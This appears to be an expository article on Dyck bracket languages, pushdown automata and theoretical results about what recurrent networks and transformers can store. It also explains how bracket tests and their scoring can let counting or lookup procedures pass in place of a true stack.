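# Testing whether a neural network has learned a stack: bracket languages, pushdown automata and interpretability

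## Brackets, stacks and the Chomsky hierarchy

A bracket language is a set of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and pairs can nest but not cross. The string `([]())` belongs to such a language, but `([)]` does not because its pairs cross. With more than one type of bracket, the textbook way to check a string is to keep a stack, a memory in which items are added and removed only at the top. A pushdown automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states plus a stack, and matching nested brackets is the standard task that calls for one.

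Researchers have trained neural networks on languages of this family since the 1990s. These languages are useful for this because theorists know exactly what the right procedure is, while the procedure a trained network uses is hard to read from its weights. A network that closes brackets correctly may have learned to keep a stack, found some other procedure that a person could follow, or stored many associations that happen to give right answers. Telling these apart takes some vocabulary from formal language theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts languages by the machines that can recognize them.

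### Strings, grammars and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, defined a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and a grammar as a device that produces all the strings of the language and only these. The strings need not mean anything. The set may be infinite, but the grammar has to be finite, so a useful grammar covers endlessly many strings with a few rules. Three rules are enough for two types of bracket, where ε stands for the empty string:

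`S → ( S ) S`
`S → [ S ] S`
`S → ε`

The grammar produces `([]())` from S in seven steps, rewriting the leftmost S each time: `(S)S`, `([S]S)S`, `([]S)S`, `([](S)S)S`, `([]()S)S`, `([]())S`, `([]())`. The grammar cannot produce `([)]`.

Each rule here rewrites a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it, so the grammar is context-free. Other restrictions on the rules give other classes of language. Chomsky (1959), in *On certain formal properties of grammars*, proved that each tighter set of restrictions excludes some languages that the looser grammars can generate. These classes form the four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, and each level has a matching type of machine. In the table, aⁿ means n copies of a.

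| Languages | Rules allowed | Matching machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (type 3) | One symbol becomes a letter, or a letter and one further symbol | Finite automaton: a fixed number of states and no other memory | Any number of a's |
| Context-free (type 2) | One symbol becomes any string | Pushdown automaton: finite states plus a stack | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive (type 1) | One symbol becomes a non-empty string, possibly only between given neighbours | Linear bounded automaton: a Turing machine whose tape grows only in proportion to the input | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
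| Recursively enumerable (type 0) | No restriction | Turing machine | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

Bracket languages are above the lowest level of the hierarchy because a finite automaton cannot keep track of unlimited nesting. With two types of bracket, a string can open with m brackets in 2ᵐ ways. Each opening needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so the automaton must be in a different state after each one. It therefore needs at least 2ᵐ states, and no fixed number is enough for every m. Chomsky used this argument against finite-state grammars for mirror-image languages, whose sentences consist of a string followed by its reverse.

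Counter automata cut across the levels of the hierarchy. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) studies finite automata with a fixed number of counters, each of which stores only a number. At each symbol, the machine changes state and either adds a constant to each counter or resets it, depending on the current state, the symbol and which counters are zero. On `aabb`, a counter that goes up for a and down for b passes through 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. Machines limited to one step per symbol can accept aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, which is not context-free, but cannot accept the context-free language of palindromes. Without a time limit, a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine.

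### The pushdown automaton, symbol by symbol

A pushdown automaton runs on a finite list of instructions. In *Pushdown Automata* (Hoogeboom and Engelfriet, 2004), each instruction names a state, an input symbol (or none) and the symbol on top of the stack. When all of these match, the machine replaces the top symbol with a given string of symbols and moves to a given state. It has no access to anything below the top. It accepts if it can read the whole input and end in a designated state or, in an equally powerful version, with an empty stack. If several instructions can match at once, the machine is nondeterministic and accepts if some sequence of choices succeeds.

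Pushdown automata and context-free grammars describe exactly the same languages. Chomsky proved this in 1962 in *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage*, and Hoogeboom and Engelfriet also credit Evey and Schützenberger. To turn a grammar into an automaton, the proof starts the automaton with the grammar's start symbol on its stack. When the top symbol is one that the grammar can rewrite, the automaton replaces it with the right-hand side of one of that symbol's rules. When the top symbol is an ordinary letter, the automaton matches it against the next input symbol and removes it. Some run of this automaton empties the stack at the end of the input exactly when the grammar generates the string. To turn an automaton into a grammar, the proof uses grammar symbols that each stand for a stretch of computation that begins in one state, ends in another and has the net effect of removing one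 item from the stack.

For brackets there is a more direct machine, and it never has to choose. It pushes every opening bracket. At a closing bracket it pops the top item if the types agree, and if they do not, no instruction fits and the machine stops without accepting. Here is its run on `([]())`:

| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` |
| `[` | push | `([` |
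| `]` | top is `[`, so pop | `(` |
| `(` | push | `((` |
| `)` | top is `(`, so pop | `(` |
| `)` | top is `(`, so pop | empty |

The input has ended and no brackets remain on the stack, so the machine accepts. (The formal version also keeps a marker at the bottom of the stack to detect when no brackets remain.) The next table compares the machine's run on `([)]` with two counting schemes, one with a single counter for all brackets and one with a separate counter for each type.

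| Symbol read | Stack | Single counter | Round counter | Square counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `[` | `([` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `)` | top is `[`: reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `]` | (already stopped) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single counter never drops below zero and finishes at zero, so it wrongly accepts the string, as does the pair of counters. The pair tracks how many brackets of each type are open, but not the order in which they opened. It therefore recognizes a different language, which Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) call Shuffle-2 in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*. Shuffle-2 contains every interleaving of a well-nested string of round brackets with a well-nested string of square ones. After `([`, it allows either closing bracket, while proper nesting allows only `]`.

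A counter is a stack with only one kind of item, so its height is the only information it holds. *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage* notes that a pushdown automaton whose moves ignore the symbol on top of the stack is using its storage "simply as a counter" and cannot accept the mirror-image strings.

### The Dyck languages

Languages of well-nested brackets are called Dyck languages, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, so the three-rule grammar above generates Dyck-2. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `([{}])` it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A string of one bracket type belongs to Dyck-1 if and only if its depth never goes negative and ends at zero, so one counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1. With two or more types, a recognizer must also track the top of the stack, which is the most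 recently opened bracket that is still open, because the next closing bracket must match its type.

Dyck-1 and Dyck-k allow brackets to nest to any depth. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), which contains only the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds m, in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. They limited depth because people lose track of clauses nested inside clauses, and such nesting rarely goes more than three deep in natural language, though a shallow dependency may span many words. The limit also makes the language finite-state, so a machine without an unbounded stack can in principle handle it.

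Capping nesting depth can change an experiment's results. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), small transformers solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size tested when depth was capped at four, but only up to length 64 without the cap. Papers also use the name "Dyck-2" for different languages. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), it has one type of bracket and a maximum depth of two, which makes it far easier than the Dyck-2 defined above.

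### Why Dyck became the standard test

Dyck languages are special because any context-free language can be built from one in two steps. The first step keeps only the Dyck strings that also belong to some regular language. The second replaces each bracket with a fixed string, possibly the empty one (mathematicians call such a replacement a homomorphism). This is a 1959 theorem of Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, and Roos (2025) gives a computer-checked proof in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*.

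For example, we can get exactly the even-length palindromes over the letters `a` and `b` from Dyck-2. We first keep only the strings in which every opening bracket comes before every closing one, a condition that a finite automaton can check. We then replace each round bracket with `a` and each square bracket with `b`, so `([])` becomes `abba`.

Hoogeboom and Engelfriet explain the theorem in terms of a pushdown automaton. Suppose each push is recorded as an opening bracket and each pop as the matching closing bracket. The record is a possible history of a stack exactly when it is a Dyck string, and a finite automaton can handle everything else the machine does. Two types of bracket are enough, because each symbol in a larger stack alphabet can be encoded as a short string over two symbols. Dyck-2 therefore contains all the difficulty of using a stack and little else, which is an excellent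 reason to test networks on it.

The Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem is a poor reason to conclude that a network which handles Dyck languages can handle any context-free language. In a Dyck string, each symbol determines whether to push or pop. Replacing brackets with letters can remove that information. For example, `([])` becomes `abba` if both round brackets become `a` and both square brackets become `b`. A machine reading from left to right then has to guess where the middle is, and Hoogeboom and Engelfriet show that no deterministic pushdown automaton accepts the palindromes. The theorem relates sets of strings, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with a perfect record on Dyck could learn to recover pushes and pops from input that hides them.

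### Three kinds of network

In the most common set-up, a network reads a string and, after each symbol, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the symbols that actually come next.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simple version, the update is hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), where xₜ encodes the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, training sets W, U and b, and σ squeezes each number into a fixed range. The network predicts the next symbol from hₜ alone, so hₜ must hold all the information about the open brackets that later predictions require.

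The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a second vector, the memory cell, whose update is cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new candidate c̃ₜ is added. When both gates are fully open and the candidate is plus or minus one, an entry of the cell goes up or down by one at each step, so it acts as a counter. Merrill uses this behaviour to link LSTMs to counter machines.

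A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the string, rather than compressing the past into one running state, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Its central component, the attention head, computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Information can therefore pass directly from an opening bracket to a closing bracket hundreds of symbols later. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector already at the position. This running sum, which every layer reads and updates, is called the residual stream.

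### Stack strategy, unstructured memory and other procedures

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a typical case of networks that pass the test. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each and were trained on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10). On new strings, they scored between 98.2 and 100 percent on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. These scores leave open whether the transformers learned to use a stack.

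A network with a stack strategy keeps an ordered record of the open brackets and updates it by the same push and pop rule at every depth. The obvious alternative is unstructured memory, in which the network gets right answers from stored associations between inputs and answers rather than from a reusable rule. Such a network might store one association from `([` to `]`, another from `([]` to `)`, and so on for the cases in its training data. Chomsky similarly remarked that a grammar without recursive steps would be little better than a list of strings.

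Memorizing the training strings cannot explain the scores just given. The test strings were new, and with twenty bracket types there are about ten trillion ways to have ten brackets open at once. But a network might instead learn looser associations, such as which symbol tends to follow the last few. How well it could score using only these depends on the test.

Besides using a stack or unstructured memory, a network can count, which is an understandable procedure and a correct one for Dyck-1. This makes it harder to claim that a network trained on only one type of bracket has "stack representations". Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activations, to identify stack depth, and then removed the corresponding component from the network.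 In a counter language, depth is also what a counter holds, so a finding of this sort can be evidence that the network tracks and uses depth, but not that it uses a stack rather than a counter.

A counter can also check that a string is well formed without representing any of its structure. Merrill's example is logical expressions with the operator in front, such as ∨ 0 1 for "0 or 1". The counter adds one for each two-place operator and subtracts one for each value, and the expression is well formed if the count first reaches −1 at the last symbol. For ∨ 0 1, the count runs 1, 0, −1. But Merrill proves that no real-time counter machine can determine whether such expressions are true, because that depends on which operator governs which values.

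Another procedure, which suits a transformer especially well, handles any number of bracket types by using depth to look up the matching bracket. It labels each opening bracket with the depth just after it. To find the next legal closing bracket, it computes the current depth and looks up the most recent opening bracket with that label. After `([](`, the depth is 2, and both the `[` in second place and the `(` in fourth place have the label 2. The `(` is more recent, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. The rule always finds the top of the stack because a second bracket can open at a given depth only after the first has closed. The procedure doesn't push or pop anything, and closed brackets remain in the string.

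Some papers describe their experiments in terms that overlook this possibility. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses Dyck-(30,5) to test whether a model can learn "the underlying stack rule", with training strings of at most 40 symbols and test strings of up to 2,560. High accuracy at that length would be strong evidence against a memorized list. It would not favour a stack over lookup by depth, because the two procedures give identical answers on every string as long as the depth is exact. They differ in what the network has to hold at the current position. A stack strategy needs the types of all the open brackets there, in order, while lookup needs only the depth and can leave each type at its bracket's position until a closing bracket has to be matched.

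## What theory says a network can store

How much a network must store to match brackets depends on how precisely it represents numbers, how deeply the brackets nest, and whether it compresses the string into one running state or keeps a vector for every position. Theorists prove that networks below a certain size must fail, and they build networks by hand, choosing every weight, to show that a certain size is enough. A hand-built network proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

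### Fixed precision makes a recurrent network a finite automaton

A recurrent network with d hidden units, each stored in p bits, has at most 2^(dp) possible hidden states. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the symbol just read, so the network is a finite automaton and can recognize only regular languages.

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved this and its converse, that a simple RNN can simulate any finite automaton. Their network has one hidden unit for each symbol-state pair. A unit switches on only if it receives signals from both the current symbol and the unit that stands for the previous state. Exactly one unit is on at any time, so the network is in effect a lookup table for the automaton's moves.

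Unlimited Dyck-2 is not regular, so no network with finitely many states can recognize it. Still, ten units of 32 bits each have up to 2³²⁰ joint values, in principle enough for Dyck-2 strings nested 319 deep. It is harder to determine whether a network can use that many states effectively.

Dyck-(k,m) is regular because the depth limit leaves only finitely many possible stacks. There is one empty stack, k stacks with one bracket, k² with two, and so on up to kᵐ, which makes (k^(m+1) − 1)/(k − 1) in total when k is at least 2. An automaton with one state for each stack, plus one for strings that have already gone wrong, recognizes the language. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 stacks:

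- the empty stack
- `(` and `[`
- `((`, `([`, `[(` and `[[`
- the eight sequences of three opening brackets

Four bits are enough to give each of them its own label.

### A whole stack in one number

With unlimited precision, a single number can hold a stack of any height. Korsky and Berwick write the stack as binary digits after the point, with the top of the stack first, 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. If the current number is s, each symbol changes it as follows:

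| Symbol read | New number |
|---|---|
| `(` | s/2 |
| `[` | s/2 + 1/2 |
| `)` | 2s |
| `]` | 2s − 1 |

Dividing by two moves every binary digit one place to the right, which makes room for a new first digit, and multiplying by two moves the digits back. On `[()[()]]`, the number starts at 0 and then takes the binary values 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 0.011, 0.11, 0.1 and 0.

This simple code gives 0 for both a lone `(` and an empty stack. The full construction for k bracket types avoids this by writing the number in base 2k + 1 and using only the digits 2, 4, 6 and so on. A simple RNN also applies the same weight matrix at every step, so it cannot divide after one symbol and multiply after another. Korsky and Berwick's network instead does both at every step, in two separate units, and the input symbol adds a large negative number to the unit with the wrong result. The activation function turns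 negative numbers into zero, so only the right result remains. Four more units detect a mismatched closing bracket and keep a record of it. These six hidden units are enough to recognize Dyck-k for every k.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, use a similar code to simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton directly. They write the stack as a base-4 fraction v with the digits 1 and 3. For brackets, pushing `(` changes v to v/4 + 1/4, pushing `[` changes it to v/4 + 3/4, and a pop reverses the push. After `(`, v is 1/4. After `([`, v is 13/16, and popping the `[` gives 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4 again.

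Each additional open bracket takes two more binary digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold about twelve open brackets in this code. The precision has to grow with depth but not with length. As Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, some fixed precision is therefore enough for strings of any length if their depth is bounded.

### Slots for the open brackets

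Hewitt and colleagues worked out how few units a recurrent network needs to generate Dyck-(k,m) when each unit has fixed precision. They count a network as generating the language if, after every valid prefix, it gives each permitted next symbol a probability of at least some fixed ε and every other symbol a probability below ε.

The most direct solution gives every state of the automaton its own unit, which takes on the order of k^(m+1) units. Hewitt and colleagues replaced this with a memory of m slots, one for each bracket that can be open at once. The table gives the number of units for each method, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and logarithms are to base 2.

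| Method | Units | k = 2, m = 3 | k = 100,000, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per state | order k^(m+1) | 15 | 10²⁰ |
| Slots in a simple RNN | 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m | 12 | 300 |
| Slots in an LSTM | 3m⌈log k⌉ − m | 6 | 150 |

The saving is small for two bracket types. The last column is Hewitt and colleagues' example, with as many bracket types as a language model might have words. Their figure of 10²⁰ comes from k^(m+1), which overestimates the number of stacks. The exact number is about 10¹⁵. A network with 10¹⁵ units would be just as impractical, but many ordinary LSTMs have more than 150 units.

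The LSTM keeps the bottom of the stack in slot 1 and fills the slots in order. Suppose each slot has two units, set to 1,0 for a round bracket, 0,1 for a square one and 0,0 for none. With m = 3, the memory cell after `([` is 1,0 | 0,1 | 0,0. To push another bracket, the LSTM opens the input gate only at slot 3, the first free slot, and uses the forget gate to preserve the other slots. To pop the square bracket, it closes the forget gate at slot 2, which erases that slot and leaves 1,0 | 0,0 | 0,0. The output gate passes on only the slot at the top of the stack, which determines the type of the next closing bracket.

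A simple RNN has no gates, so it stores the stack differently from an LSTM. The top of the stack is always in slot 1, a push shifts every slot one place down, and a pop shifts every slot one place up. Because the weight matrix has to be the same at every step, the network computes both shifts and stores them in separate halves of the hidden state. It then uses the input symbol to set the half holding the wrong shift to zero, so it needs twice as many units as the LSTM.

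With one unit for each of the k bracket types, each slot would need k units. A binary code needs only about log k, but the network reads a slot by taking a weighted sum of its units, and this sum can fail to distinguish one plain binary code from another. For instance, a sum that detects 01 by checking for its 1 gives the same result for 11. Hewitt and colleagues solved this by storing each code with its complement, so 01 becomes 01 10 and 11 becomes 11 00. The sum then counts the matching digits and is highest only for the right code. With some further units that simplify the arithmetic, each slot takes 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units.

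No other recurrent method can do much better. There are kᵐ possible stacks with m open brackets, and each needs a separate state, as in a finite automaton. The number of hidden states, 2^(dp), must therefore be at least kᵐ, so d must be at least (m log k)/p. For m = 3, the hidden state must hold at least 3 bits when k = 2 and about 50 when k = 100,000. The argument covers any update rule that reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only its hidden state.

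### Hahn's limit on transformers

The bound on recurrent networks does not apply to a transformer, because its memory grows with the length of the string. Transformers have difficulty combining information from many positions with a fixed number of layers.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognize even Dyck-1 at every length. In hard attention, each head returns the value from the single highest-scoring position. The proof shows that, for any such transformer, one can choose a small share of the input symbols so that they capture the attention of its heads. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not depend on the string's length.

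To apply this to brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing ones, then fixes the other symbols that capture attention. The remaining symbols can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. In a long enough string, almost none of them affect the output, so the transformer must misclassify some strings.

This limit does not follow the Chomsky hierarchy. By the same argument, hard attention cannot recognize the bit strings with an even number of 1s, a regular language that needs only two states. Yet with suitable position information it can recognize aⁿbⁿ, which is not regular, by checking that no b appears in the first half of the string and no a in the second. A single misplaced letter is therefore enough to reject a string. Hahn's proof applies to languages in which fixing a few symbols never determines whether the whole string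 belongs.

For ordinary soft attention, which takes a weighted average over positions, Hahn proved a weaker result. If the network's functions are smooth enough, changing one symbol in a long string can change the output only slightly. The network may still classify strings correctly, but its confidence falls as they get longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that this loss of confidence can be avoided. They built a transformer that determines with perfect accuracy whether the number of 1s in a bit string is odd. They then made it as confident as they liked using layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector and can enlarge small differences.

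### Matching brackets in two layers

Limiting nesting depth is another way to get around Hahn's result. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, built a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-(k,m) by using depth to look up brackets, as described at the end of the previous section. The vector at each position starts with a code for the bracket's type, a bit oⱼ that is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones, and the position divided by the string's length, j/n.

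**Layer 1 computes depth.** One attention head averages over every position up to the current one, with a value of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i the average is dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the depth. The feed-forward network, with layer normalization, then converts the depth d into a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with tan θ = d/(m + 2 − d). The dot product of two such points is exactly 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10m²) if they differ.

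**Layer 2 finds the latest opening bracket at that depth.** From position i, the score of an earlier position j, or of i itself, is

20m² × (point for dᵢ · point for dⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The first term is largest when the depths are equal, the second is larger for later positions, and the third adds 2 for an opening bracket. The head returns the vector from the highest-scoring position. For example, take the third symbol of `([])`, with m = 3 and n = 4. The depth there is 1, and the scores are:

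| Position | Bracket | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Opening term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 180 | 0.25 | 2 | 182.25 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 169.51 | 0.50 | 2 | 172.01 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 180 | 0.75 | 0 | 180.75 |

Position 1 has the highest score, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. A start marker acts as an opening bracket at depth zero. When the start marker has the highest score, no bracket is open and the string may end.

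Each of the transformer's vectors needs only on the order of log k numbers, whatever the maximum depth, whereas a recurrent network needs on the order of m log k. However, the transformer keeps a vector for each of the n positions, its running time grows with n², and its numbers need on the order of log n bits. Yao and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer whose precision grows more slowly than log n cannot recognize even Dyck-(k,2). Trained two-layer transformers can resemble their construction, and those in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* directed nearly all of their second-layer attention to the top of the stack.

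Yao and colleagues also built a transformer that recognizes Dyck-(k,m) without computing depth, using m + 1 layers of hard attention. In each of the first m layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and neighbours that form a pair drop out. On `([()])` the inner round brackets drop out first, then the square ones, then the outer round ones. The last layer checks for unmatched or mismatched brackets.

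### Unlimited depth, and grammars without recursion

In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) removed the depth limit and the need for position codes. Their transformer derives each position from a start marker. When attention is spread evenly over the marker and the i symbols after it, the marker receives 1/(i + 1) of the attention, which determines i. A second layer computes depth and a third fetches the type of the matching bracket, so three layers can generate Dyck-k. Recognition takes five layers because the network must also check every earlier closing bracket. The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers, and they leave open whether ordinary floating-point arithmetic could do the same operations.

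Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformers, that a one-layer transformer cannot recognize Dyck languages unless its size grows with the length of the string. Their two-layer network for Dyck-1 works at any length if an outside check tests whether two of its final numbers are exactly zero. To produce a single yes or no itself, the network would have to distinguish numbers as small as 1/n² from zero, where n is the length of the string, so its weights would depend on the longest string allowed.

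In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) went beyond brackets to grammars without recursion, in which every derivation tree has the same depth d. These grammars generate finite languages, so a large enough network could memorize them, but its size would grow exponentially. An equivalent finite automaton can need on the order of |N|ᵈ states, where |N| is the number of grammar symbols that rules can rewrite. Nandakumar and colleagues built a transformer with d blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. Each block gathers the symbols that belong together at one level of the tree and looks up which rule could have produced them.

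This network is partly a table that stores rules rather than sentences. Its size grows with the square of the number of rules and in proportion to the number of tree shapes, which can be very large. If the trees follow the nesting of brackets, for example, twenty brackets of a single type can nest in 16,796 ways.

The transformer results depend on quite different assumptions:

| Result | Nesting | Precision | Attention |
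|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn: Dyck-1 is impossible | Unlimited | Any | Hard |
| Yao and colleagues: two layers generate Dyck-(k,m) | At most m | Order log n bits | Even in layer 1, highest score only in layer 2 |
| Yao and colleagues: m + 1 layers recognize Dyck-(k,m) | At most m | Order log n bits | Hard, in both directions |
| Hayakawa and Sato: three layers generate Dyck-k, five recognize it | Unlimited | Infinite | Soft, to earlier positions only |
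| Nandakumar and colleagues: d blocks and 5d + 7 further layers | Fixed tree depth d, no recursion | Exact real numbers | Fixed by position, whatever the symbols |

### Why a finite test cannot identify the algorithm

On any finite test, a large enough table gives the same answers as a stack. When depth is bounded, even an infinite test can't distinguish a stack from some finite automata. For Dyck-(2,3), an automaton with a separate state for each of the 15 possible stacks agrees with a real stack on every string. Every recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton, so whether it has a stack strategy depends on how its states are organized. A slot memory uses the same operation to push a bracket at every depth, whereas a network with one unit per state has a separate connection for each push from each stack.

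A test can still show that a table would not fit in the network. The smallest transformer in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* had 15,424 parameters, which hold about 494,000 bits at 32 bits each. Choosing one of twenty closing brackets takes about 4.3 bits, so the parameters could store at most about 114,000 unrelated answers. Dyck-(20,10) has about ten trillion stacks of full depth. If the network closed brackets correctly on a random sample of these stacks, it could not be using a separate entry for each one. The sample need not be large, because a table that small would fail on most of it.

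This argument works only if the network must store a separate answer for each test case. If most brackets in the test close immediately after they open, twenty associations, one for each bracket type, are enough to answer most cases. The number of different strings in a test can therefore greatly overstate how much a network must store to pass it.

Hewitt and colleagues made a similar argument about their trained LSTMs, which closed brackets almost perfectly in strings longer than those in training. For the larger languages, training had covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so they concluded that the LSTMs were not learning "structureless DFA states" (a DFA is a deterministic finite automaton). This is good evidence against a table, but it does not show that the LSTMs use the slot memory, because a stack packed into a few high-precision numbers would also be compact and generalize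 to unseen stacks. A transformer has still more options, including looking up brackets by depth and removing matched pairs layer by layer.

These compact procedures fail differently when they run out of room. When a stack packed into one number exceeds that number's precision, rounding destroys the last digits, which stand for the brackets that opened first. The network would then close the inner brackets correctly and fail on the outer ones. A full slot memory in an LSTM has no place for the newest bracket, so its errors would begin at the innermost level. In Yao and colleagues' two-layer transformer, neighbouring depths at position i differ by only 1/i in the averaged count, so rounding would eventually confuse them in long strings, even shallow ones. The pattern of errors can therefore be a weak clue to the procedure, because a trained transformer may also fail on long strings if it never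 saw such late positions in training.

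## How bracket tests are built and which shortcuts pass them

Even when two tests use the same bracket language, a network may need to track the order of the open brackets to pass one but only count them to pass the other. The difference often depends on a detail such as how the researchers made the invalid strings.

### Four formats, one string

In the accept-or-reject format, also called recognition, the network reads a whole string and gives one answer. For `([]())` the right answer is "accept". In the other three formats, it answers partway through:

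| Read so far | Legal next symbols | Next closing bracket | Shortest completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` `[` `)` | `)` | `)` |
| `([` | `(` `[` `]` | `]` | `])` |
| `([]` | `(` `[` `)` | `)` | `)` |
| `([](` | `(` `[` `)` | `)` | `))` |
| `([]()` | `(` `[` `)` | `)` | `)` |
| `([]())` | `(` `[` end | none | nothing |

Recognition matches the theory most closely, because the Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that accept or reject their strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) argues that experiments meant to test the theory should use recognition too, and introduces FLaRe, a benchmark of 18 languages including Dyck-(2,3). But recognition provides only one bit of feedback per training string, and it requires researchers to supply invalid strings, which can introduce shortcuts.

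Predicting the set of legal next symbols requires only valid strings. Suzgun and colleagues had their networks score each symbol between 0 and 1, and counted a symbol as predicted if it scored at least 0.5. A network that always predicts the correct set can also recognize the language. An invalid string either contains an illegal symbol or ends with brackets still open. Everything before the first illegal symbol or the early ending is the start of some valid string, so the network predicts the correct set at that point. That set excludes the illegal symbol or the ending, so the network can reject the string.

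When the task is to predict the next closing bracket, researchers ignore the opening brackets, because nothing in the string determines which one comes next. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) took the closing bracket with the highest predicted probability as the network's answer, so their networks never had to detect whether any bracket was open. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* requires networks to detect this by adding a special symbol as the right answer when the stack is empty.

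Completion tasks vary more, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) notes that some papers accept any valid completion while others accept only the shortest. After `([`, both `])` and `][])` are valid, but `])` is the shortest. The shortest completion consists of the closing brackets for all the open ones, starting from the top of the stack. Of these formats, only the shortest-completion task requires the network to output the whole stack.

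### What counts as a right answer

Suppose a network gives the right answer at 99 percent of positions, and its errors are independent of each other. The share of strings with no errors is then 0.99ⁿ, where n is the length:

| String length | Strings entirely right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so accuracy per symbol and accuracy per string don't determine each other. In strings of 100 symbols, an error rate of 1 percent per symbol averages one error per string. Accuracy per string is then zero if every string has exactly one error, but 99 percent if all the errors fall in 1 percent of the strings.

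Suzgun et al. and Bhattamishra et al. both count a string as correct only if every output is right. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* does the same, and treats a length as solved when a network gets at least 90 percent of strings entirely right. Reaching that threshold at length 256 requires about 99.96 percent accuracy per position if errors are independent.

A third rule, used by Friedman and colleagues and by *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, scores only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. A matched pair encloses an even number of symbols, so the distance between its brackets is odd. The shortest distance that counts is therefore eleven positions, with five complete pairs inside. This rule removes the easiest cases, but the score is still an average over positions, so a network can score well without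 getting many whole strings right.

### What counting can pass

One counter is enough for Dyck-1 in any of the four formats. With more types, whether counting is enough depends on the language. Shuffle-k is Shuffle-2 extended to k bracket types, each well nested on its own. For example, `()` and `[]` interleave in six ways:

- properly nested: `()[]`, `[]()`, `([])` and `[()]`
- crossed: `([)]` and `[(])`

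All six belong to Shuffle-2, but only the first four belong to Dyck-2. A network with one counter per bracket type can handle Shuffle-k perfectly, because a closing bracket is legal whenever the counter for its type is above zero.

This makes Shuffle-k a good control. Suzgun and colleagues encoded each set of legal closing brackets as a number, adding 1 for `)` and 2 for `]`. On `([])`, the targets are 1, 2, 1, 0 for Dyck-2 and 1, 3, 1, 0 for Shuffle-2. The inputs are identical and only the second target differs, so a network that learns Shuffle-2 but fails on Dyck-2, as their LSTMs did, has probably learned to count brackets but not to track their order.

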